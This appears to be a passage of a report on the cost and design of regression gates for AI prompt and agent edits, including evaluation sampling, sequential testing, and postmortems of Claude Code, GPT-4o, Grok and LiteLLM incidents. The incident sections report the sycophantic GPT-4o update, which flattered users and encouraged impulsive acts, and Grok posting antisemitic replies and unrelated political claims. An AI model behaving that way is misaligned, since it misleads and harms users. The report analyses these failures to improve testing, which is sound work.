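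ACES can skip the remaining attempts at a case once one has passed. This saves money, but the evaluation then measures whether the agent can succeed at all rather than how often it does. It would almost never detect an edit that lowered a case's pass rate from 95% to 70%, because the agent would still succeed at least once in three attempts 97% of the time.

Runs also take longer when the agent has more skills to choose from. The mean time rose from 258 seconds with one visible skill to 451 seconds with 20 and 1,290 seconds with 50. With 20 visible skills, the shop's 240 runs would take 30 hours one after another, or about an hour and a half if run 20 at a time. With 50, they would take 86 hours, or a little over four hours if run 20 at a time. Kevin and colleagues treat the 50-skill setting as a special test for releases, which seems right given those times.

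### Costs that don't appear on the model bill

If people grade the runs, their time can easily cost more than the runs themselves. At three minutes per conversation, grading 1,740 conversations takes a person 87 hours. At $40 an hour, that is $3,480, two and a half times the price of the runs. The shop could instead have a program or a model grade everything and ask people to check only the tasks where the verdict changed between versions. With 87 such tasks, they would read 174 conversations in about nine hours. But they would never see a task where the automatic grader made the same mistake on both versions.

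A suite also needs upkeep. If the shop shortens its return deadline from 30 days to 14, every reference answer that mentions 30 days becomes wrong, and the gate will start penalizing correct replies. Reviewing 200 tasks every quarter, at ten minutes each, takes 133 hours a year, and cheaper models won't reduce that time.

Behavioral evaluation also takes time. Running the 519-question suite in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, which tests an analytics agent at Meta, takes about three hours. The team recorded 574 runs in 52 days, about 11 a day. Developers who have to wait hours for a result are likely to bundle several edits into one evaluation, and then they can't tell from a bad result which edit caused it.

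False alarms also waste time. A two-sided test at the 5% level will show a significant decline for about 2.5% of harmless edits. A simple cutoff can produce many more false alarms. If each of the 200 tasks passes 95% of the time with either version, the shop's rule that a new version may score at most two percentage points below the old one would reject about 15% of harmless edits.

*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) reports a small demonstration from the software company Verne. Arnob ran Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, ten times on the same 150 math problems. Ten of the 45 pairs of runs differed by at least three points, but a paired test flagged none of them. This is one company's test of one model, but the same arithmetic applies to any suite of that size.

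Developers also learn to rerun a gate that often fails harmless edits. If a harmful edit has a 50% chance of failing on each attempt and the developer may retry once, the edit gets through 75% of the time.

### Running less of the suite

The easiest way to save money is to run the cheap checks first. If form checks reject one edit in 50 before a $1,390 comparison, they save about $28 per edit and cost almost nothing. Next, the shop could run a $16 live trial of the new version on 20 tasks and stop if it passes fewer than 12. This would stop 94% of edits that lower the pass rate to 40%, and only 1% of versions that still pass 80%.

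Choosing which tasks to run is harder. Asgari and colleagues used published results from ten benchmarks to compare 14 ways of choosing tasks without running the agent first. One method sorts tasks into categories by features such as their source, their length and whether they include an error trace, then takes one task from each category in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex, running 100 of the 500 software problems cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated pass rate was within 0.8 points of the full score. That error was smaller than the method's median across 13 agents, which was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random selection.

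The 0.8-point error measures how close the 100-task sample came to one version's score on the full suite, and that score also varies from run to run. It is not the smallest regression that 100 tasks can detect. If 10% of results change between versions, a paired comparison on 100 tasks can reliably detect only falls of about nine points or more.

Asgari and colleagues also had a language model pick the tasks that looked hardest. At a budget of 100 tasks, this method found a median of 53.0 failures, compared with 27.4 for random selection. But hard tasks take longer to run, so they cost $80 instead of $45, and the method found only about 9% more failures per dollar. On a second set of software problems, in several programming languages, random selection found more failures per dollar. The hard tasks also gave a misleading pass rate, with a median error of 25.8 points.

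Hard tasks also pose a problem for a regression gate, because the new version can't do worse on a task the old version already fails. A suite of the agent's known failures is therefore nearly useless for finding regressions, though it is useful for finding improvements.

The Meta team also tried several methods. The most accurate chose each question based on the previous answers, and its estimate of the full score from 200 of the 519 questions was off by 1.03 points on average. The team adopted fixed subsets despite their slightly larger error because they are simpler to run and allow question-by-question comparisons. It recommends choosing the subset again after major changes and running the full suite periodically. The team didn't measure how many regressions the subsets would miss or how many false alarms they would raise, which matter most for a gate.

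Reusing old results worked less well. When the team assumed that questions with stable histories would keep their usual results and ran only the remaining 20%, the average error was 7.36 points. This method is particularly risky for a regression gate because it assumes that reliable tasks still pass, when a harmful edit might have made them fail.

*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) instead looks for tasks that are informative when an agent runs them only once. Using repeated public results on 113 coding tasks, it found 22 whose single-run results consistently tracked the full benchmark score when agents received partial credit for the share of new tests passed. Pass-or-fail grading reduced this to 11, so partial credit seems to be an easy way to get more information from each run.

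Conn then used a small set of tasks to revise his own agent's skills and instructions. Thirteen evaluations cost $27.86 in total. The version he adopted cost $1.75 to evaluate instead of $4.18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Its score also rose from 36.46% to 42.36%, but a gain of that size could easily be noise in such a small test (p = 0.326). For less than $30, a developer can therefore find out whether an edit makes an agent much cheaper, but probably not whether it raises or lowers the agent's score by a few points.

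### Looking where the edit had an effect

None of these methods takes account of the edit itself. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) does, although it doesn't read the edited text. It first sorts the suite into groups of tasks on which the old version behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. It then runs one to four tasks from each group with the new version, measures how the agent's behavior and results changed, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have gotten worse. Developers can spend the rest of their budget on the highest-ranked groups.

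The researchers tried this on two real edits to the prompt of mini-SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. The first edit looks harmless: the developers reworded the instructions for submitting finished work and renamed the submission command. With the model Devstral Small 2, the share of problems solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and 28 of the 52 groups got worse. The second edit replaced text commands with tool calls. It raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 groups got worse.

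CASPER found the worse groups sooner than a random ordering. On a measure that rewards finding them early in the list, it scored 27–49% higher for the two prompt edits and 8–46% higher for two model changes, depending mostly on how many tasks it ran from each group.

These gains are real but probably overstated. Sampling four tasks from each of the 52 groups already requires running 208 of the 500 tasks. The random ordering used no results from the new version, so a fairer baseline would have ranked the groups by the number of new failures in the same sample. The groups also averaged fewer than ten tasks, and a single extra failure was enough to count a group as worse, so some of the "regressions" may have been noise. CASPER seems more useful for finding where an edit did damage than for deciding whether it did any.

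### Stopping early

A team can also start the full suite and stop early once the result is clear. It can't simply check every hour and stop at the first significant difference, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, a test at the 5% level has an overall false-alarm rate of about 14%.

Sequential tests correct for the extra false positives that come from checking results repeatedly. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use a method from clinical trials that applies the same stricter cutoff at every check. With five checks, the cutoff at each is a significance level of about 1.6%. They tested the method on results from 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once the 95% interval for a model's score was within ±2.5 points cut the evaluation by 80%.

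Savings that large require a suite with more tasks than are needed to answer the question. If the shop's agent passes 95% of its 200 tasks, the interval is still about ±3 points after all of them have run, so this rule would never stop the evaluation early.

*AgentAssay* uses a sequential test designed for agents that must meet a fixed standard. Suppose a 90% pass rate is acceptable and 80% isn't, and the team accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a good version and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero:

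- A failed run adds log(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.69.
- A passed run adds log(0.8 / 0.9) = −0.12.
- The version fails if the total reaches 2.89 and passes if it falls to −2.25.

Five failures in a row are enough to reject the version, and 20 passes in a row are enough to accept it. Whether the true pass rate is 80% or 90%, the test needs about 54 runs on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 100.

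*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that early stopping relies on running the tasks in random order and on the model not changing during the test. If the shop's suite begins with "where is my parcel?" and ends with partial returns, the test could accept a version before running any difficult cases. Early stopping also makes rare failures harder to find. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of appearing in 54 runs.

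### Which edits should get live runs

Even with these savings, a team has to decide which edits to evaluate. Anthropic has chosen to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Kevin and colleagues reserve live comparisons for release candidates, high-risk skills and cases where a reviewer asks for one.

Let *h* be the probability that an edit is harmful, *w* the probability that the evaluation catches it, and *L* the loss if it goes live. The evaluation costs *c*, and it wrongly flags a harmless edit with probability *f*, at a cost of *F*. A live evaluation is worthwhile if

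h × w × L > c + (1 − h) × f × F

These numbers are invented, except for the price of a run. Each harmful edit lowers the shop's pass rate by three percentage points. With 10,000 chats a day, that is 300 extra failures a day. If each failure costs $5 and the shop takes a week to notice, the loss is $10,500. The shop uses the $1,390 paired comparison, which catches 80% of these edits and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless ones, at a cost of $200 in developer time.

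Out of 100 edits, the shop labels 20 as risky because they affect refunds, identity checks or tools. Four of the risky edits are harmful, as are two of the 80 routine edits.

| | No live runs | Risky edits only | Every edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the comparisons | $0 | $27,800 | $139,000 |
| Harmful edits that go live, on average | 6 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Loss from those edits | $63,000 | $29,400 | $12,600 |
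| Cost of false alarms | $0 | $80 | $470 |
| Total at $0.80 a run | $63,000 | $57,300 | $152,100 |
| Total at $0.10 a run | $63,000 | $33,000 | $30,500 |

At $0.80 a run, evaluating every edit costs more than twice as much as doing no live runs, and evaluating only the risky edits costs slightly less than doing none. At $0.10 a run, which may be closer to the price of a support chat, evaluating every edit is the cheapest policy by a small margin.

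The two policies break even when a comparison costs about $205, or $0.12 a run. If prices fell tenfold a year, a comparison that costs $1,390 today would cost $205 in about ten months. At today's price, evaluating every edit would pay for itself if a harmful edit cost the shop about $70,000 instead of $10,500, or if about one routine edit in six were harmful.

The least reliable number in this calculation is the harm rate among routine edits, because it depends on how well people can recognize a risky edit. "Be brief" and the new submission instructions for mini-SWE-agent would probably both have looked routine. The shop could evaluate a random tenth of its routine edits to estimate this rate, but eight clean results would still be compatible with a harm rate of 30%. A record of past edits that had to be reversed would help, though it would include only the harmful ones that somebody noticed.

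A gradual rollout makes *L* smaller. If 2% of customers get the new version, a three-point fall causes six extra failures a day instead of 300. If the shop can grade its live chats, it would need about eight days to detect the fall, and the extra failures would cost about $235 over that time. For small declines in ordinary quality, that is much cheaper than a $1,390 comparison, although customers bear part of the cost.

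The same reasoning doesn't apply to an edit that might cause the system to pay refunds to strangers or delete a customer's data, because a single failure in a rollout could cost more than the evaluation. If one harmful edit could cost $1 million and the evaluation had an 80% chance of catching it, the evaluation would be worth its $1,390 cost if 0.2% of such edits were harmful. An 80% chance of catching a fault that appears in one run in 1,000 would require about 1,600 runs of the new version, aimed at the situations where the fault could occur.

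## Harmful changes that passed the gates

Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and LiteLLM have published accounts of changes that passed or bypassed their checks and made their products worse. The changes range from two sentences in a prompt to a retrained model.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

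The first change, on March 4, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

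In this case the evaluation had detected the loss, and Anthropic decided that the shorter waits were worth it, but users wanted the more capable setting by default and preferred to lower it themselves for simple tasks. The evaluations may also have understated the loss, because an average can fall slightly while the hardest tasks get much worse. Anthropic hasn't published the scores, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

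The second change involved caching. Claude Code sends the conversation so far with every request, including the model's earlier reasoning, and a cache of recently processed text reduces how much has to be processed again. The cache expires when a session sits idle, so resuming a long session requires a lot of reprocessing. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to drop old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept dropping it on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. These requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

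This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10, after 15 days.

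Although the damage was to the model's behavior, a form check could have found this bug. Here is an invented test, in simplified Python, that uses a stub and a fake clock:

```python
def test_drops_old_reasoning_only_once():
    api = StubAPI()
    session = Session(api)

    session.send("Fix the login bug.")
    session.clock.advance(minutes=61)
    session.send("Go on.")
    session.send("Now add a test.")

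    assert [r.drops_reasoning for r in api.requests] == [False, True, False]
```

With the bug, the last value is True, so the test fails. The test would have to run with the same display setting as the affected users, because the other setting hid the bug. It is easy to write now that the bug is known, but in March somebody would have had to think of sending a second message after the break.

The third change was a prompt edit meant to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. Anthropic says this wordiness makes the model smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. The edit limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, with an exception for tasks that need more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the edit went live with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the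 prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reverted the edit on April 20.

A drop in one evaluation out of many could be chance, but that is less likely when two models show it. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that evaluation has, or whether the 3% is in percentage points. Reverting the prompt edit at once was reasonable even on imperfect evidence, since such edits are easy to undo. Anthropic also says the limit hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so a test of the new lines in an older prompt might have shown no drop.

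InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who found brevity instructions in the prompt after the announced revert. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the word limits that Anthropic described, so they may be separate instructions that were never part of the revert.

The three problems were hard to separate. The first two changes overlapped for 12 days and affected different users, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems.

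User logs might have helped reveal the harm. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. The audit doesn't establish how much of the shift came from each change. A behavioral evaluation could also track this shift, for instance by counting how many files an agent reads before its first edit. That count would probably change before the pass rate does, since an agent can skip its research and still get an easy task right.

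### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

This update changed the model's weights rather than its prompt. OpenAI had trained the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been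 limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of subjects such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Internal experts also talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

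OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and the unease of a few testers. It relied on the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision. Early usage and feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some experts were more worried about tone and style. But The Decoder reports that the Model Behavior team, responsible for the chatbot's tone, found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also reports that management approved the release to prioritize engagement. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*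 adds that users preferred this version in the A/B test and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. If The Decoder is right, the testers had identified the exact fault, and OpenAI's decision is harder to excuse.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule testers' vibe checks. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so this case doesn't show that a release should be stopped whenever a tester feels uneasy.

 

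OpenAI could have checked the testers' hunch within days. It could have asked them for the conversations that felt off, run the old and new versions on similar ones, and compared how often each version agreed with a user who was wrong.

Some of this also applies to prompt edits. A line such as "be warm and supportive" could make a model more agreeable, and neither an evaluation that measures only correct answers nor an A/B test that rewards friendly replies would catch it. Anthropic found that prompt changes that look harmless individually can also do damage together. The main difference is that a developer can remove a line from a prompt and rerun the tests the same day, whereas removing a reward signal means retraining the model.

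### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people who tag it in posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited its prompt to require a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that these replies stopped within a few hours.

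VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement in which xAI called the edit to Grok's prompt unauthorized and said it had circumvented the company's review process. A syntactic check would have passed the edit because the text was valid, but almost any behavioral evaluation would have caught it. Even if only one reply in ten had mentioned South Africa, asking 50 unrelated questions would have revealed the problem with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

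The second incident began on July 7, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. According to xAI's technical statement, reposted on *Groks instructies*, an update to code upstream of the chatbot appended old instructions to Grok's input. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and switched the chatbot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

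xAI tested the instructions separately and identified three lines that caused most of the damage. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human. xAI says these lines led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread, even when they contained hate speech. The instruction about tone would be harmless in many chatbots, but X contains many posts that a company would not want its chatbot to imitate.

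xAI says it normally tests a new model alone and then again once connected to Grok, using the special system prompt and a range of personas from X. It doesn't say whether the code update went through those tests. If it did, the tests missed a severe fault. It seems more likely that the team treated the update as ordinary code and didn't rerun them. A snapshot test on the complete assembled prompt would have failed as soon as the old instructions appeared, without running a model. A snapshot of the prompt file alone would have passed, because the file hadn't changed.

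The old instructions may not fully explain the antisemitic posts. Over the July 4 weekend, before the posts appeared, xAI had also edited Grok's public prompt to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI blamed the appended lines based on its own tests but published no results, so the edit to the public prompt could also have contributed.

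### A caching fault at LiteLLM

LiteLLM makes a gateway, software that passes requests between applications and the companies that run models, translating formats where necessary. In *Incident Report*, Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) describe a fault that affected customers who used Claude Code through LiteLLM and Amazon's Bedrock service.

In May 2026, Claude Code began inserting system messages in the middle of conversations. Only the newest Claude models accept system messages there. Claude Code recognizes older models by the version number in their names, but some companies gave their models names without a version number, such as "bedrock-claude". Older models with such names therefore received these messages and rejected the requests. A customer fixed this by moving every system message to the front of the request, and LiteLLM adopted the fix in a release on July 4.

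The fix stopped the errors but made caching less effective. A provider can reuse earlier work only up to the first point where a new request differs from a previous one. Claude Code added a system message about every three turns, and each time the fix changed the text at the start of the request, so the provider had to process the whole conversation again. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of input served from the cache fell from about 90% to 25–45%.

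Reading a token from the cache costs 0.1 times the normal price, and writing one costs at least 1.25 times the normal price. If a share *h* of the input comes from the cache and the rest is written to it, the average price per input token is

0.1*h* + 1.25(1 − *h*)

times the normal price. That is 0.215 at a hit rate of 90%, 0.73 at 45% and 0.96 at 25%, so input became roughly 3.4 to 4.5 times as expensive. Total spending rose two to three times, which is consistent with this because the bill also covers output.

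LiteLLM had tested the fix with single requests and confirmed that they returned a success code instead of an error code. This was a form check by the definition used here, even if a real model answered, because a gibberish reply would have produced the same code. A human reviewer and AI review bots also passed the change. Every reply remained correct, and no automated test or monitor measured cache use. A customer noticed the higher bill on July 6 and reported it on July 8. LiteLLM released a correction on July 10, six days after the faulty version.

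### How each change got through

The table assigns the seven changes to four routes past the gates, and the GPT-4o update and LiteLLM's fault each fit two of them. A change can also pass because its effect is too small to detect or because the tested build differs from the shipped one. These two explanations appear only in the last column, as possible explanations for the length limit and the caching bug.

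| Change | Time live | Route | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: medium effort | 34 days | A warning overruled | The evaluations may have understated the loss |
| Claude Code: caching bug | 15 days | The triggering state never exercised | Differences between internal and public builds also hid it, but it isn't clear how much |
| Claude Code: length limit | 4 days | The harmed quality not measured | The effect may instead have been too small for the first evaluations to detect |
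| GPT-4o update | About 5 days | The harmed quality not measured, and a warning overruled | Accounts differ on how specific the warning was |
| Grok, May | A few hours | No behavioral gate applied | Little, if xAI's account is accurate |
| Grok, July | 16 hours | No behavioral gate applied | xAI may have tested a version without the appended text, or its tests may have missed the fault |
| LiteLLM | 6 days | The triggering state never exercised, and the harmed quality not measured | Little |

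Anthropic's evaluations found a small loss from the effort change before its release, although InfoQ writes that they failed to catch any of the three issues. "A warning overruled" is a slightly harsh description of the change, since the loss was small, but it fits better than the alternatives.

The failure to catch the length limit's harm is the hardest to explain. If the first evaluations contained no tasks on which shorter explanations hurt performance, more runs of the same tasks wouldn't have helped. If they did contain such tasks, noise may have hidden the drop, since a decline of about three points can take hundreds of paired tasks to detect. A broader suite helps in both cases, so Anthropic's later finding doesn't show which explanation is correct.

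Catching LiteLLM's fault required a test that both ran a longer conversation and measured cache use. A longer conversation would still have passed if the test checked only success codes, and cache use would have looked normal in a single request.

These cases can't show how often gates fail. Companies publish a postmortem when a harmful change reaches users and enough of them complain. They rarely publish anything about a bad edit that a schema check or evaluation stopped, so a gate that blocks 99 harmful changes and misses one will appear in the public record only as a failure. The record also leaves out harmful changes that nobody noticed. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ observes that quality drops are obvious in interactive use but go unnoticed in automated pipelines until several tasks later. Small effects are probably underrepresented for the same reason, which may be why at most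 one of the seven changes passed the gates because its effect was small.

The companies also wrote most of these accounts themselves. They had access to the evidence but also had reasons to present their decisions favorably. For example, one commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic dropped old reasoning to save money rather than to reduce waiting times. If so, the company was weighing cost, not speed, against quality, though the bug would still have passed the tests in the same way.

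### What the companies changed

After the May incident, xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, a monitoring team working around the clock, and public copies of Grok's prompts. The July incident followed less than eight weeks later. The text arrived through other code, so the incident shows that the new checks covered too little, but not that they failed on prompt edits. At least three hours passed between the first bad replies that xAI observed and the shutdown, so the monitoring wasn't very fast either.

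Publishing prompts helps with accountability, but it isn't a gate, because the public sees an edit only once it is live or about to be. Published prompts also may not include text that other code adds later. xAI continued to publish edits. Willison reports that when it changed Grok 4's prompt to stop the model from deferring to the views of Elon Musk or the company, it shared the new wording on GitHub. After July, xAI also said it had removed the old code, rebuilt the system, added monitoring and new checks before release, and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. Those simulations would be a good permanent test, but xAI hasn't said whether it runs them on every change.

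In response, Anthropic runs a broad set of evaluations on every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. This should stop prompt edits from going live without any behavioral gate, and it reduces the risk of missing harm because no test measures the affected quality or because the effect is small. Two members of the Claude Code team described the process to Willison (2026) in July 2026, in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. A designated owner must also approve every edit. The team has begun to turn user complaints into behavioral evaluations, such as complaints that Claude stops after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. When asked, Cat Wu said these tests don't give complete confidence in a prompt edit.

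That same month, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* announced that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, while older models kept the full version. An edit of that size suggests that Anthropic trusts its new evaluations, but it isn't evidence that they catch more regressions than the old ones. To show that they do, Anthropic would have to publish how many harmful edits the evaluations have stopped and how many have still reached users.

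OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. These would probably have caught the April update, but they don't detect other problems that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try new versions first. The Decoder reports that the March version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy issues, so a gate that only required a new model to be no worse than the last one could have passed a model that was still too sycophantic. An absolute limit on sycophancy would be better.

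LiteLLM has the best evidence of a working remedy for states that tests never reach. Wang and colleagues report that the new regression tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code, which shows directly that they detect this fault. By July 21, LiteLLM had also added live tests that fail when a system message in mid-conversation makes a session lose its cache, and a weekly load test that flags unusual spending, cache use, delays and errors. A longer test session of about 250,000 tokens was still in progress. These measures cover both cost and conversation length, so they address both ways the fault got past LiteLLM's checks. Customers who use a different Bedrock interface still lose part of their cache, because that interface accepts system messages only at the start of a conversation.

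Anthropic relied more on code review to prevent another caching bug. It reran its review tool on the faulty code changes, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the other relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is therefore giving the tool access to more repositories. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug and doesn't show how many false alarms the tool would raise on harmless changes. The team now adds code changes that caused incidents to a test set for the tool, which should partly address these limits over time. A test with a fake clock would still be a cheaper and more dependable safeguard against this particular bug.

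Anthropic wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code, to close the gap between the builds it tests and the builds it ships. This should help in general, but it might not have exposed the caching bug, which stayed hidden in most command-line sessions even when Anthropic tested external builds. Staff would also have had to leave sessions idle for an hour and then notice that the model had become forgetful.

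Overruled warnings are the hardest to prevent with software. OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It now measures at least some behavior of this kind, as its disclosure about the omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol's reports shows, but it released the models anyway. Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might trade intelligence for something else. A gradual rollout of the effort change would have exposed fewer users, but complaints started soon after the release, and Anthropic spent most of the 34 days trying to make the new default work.
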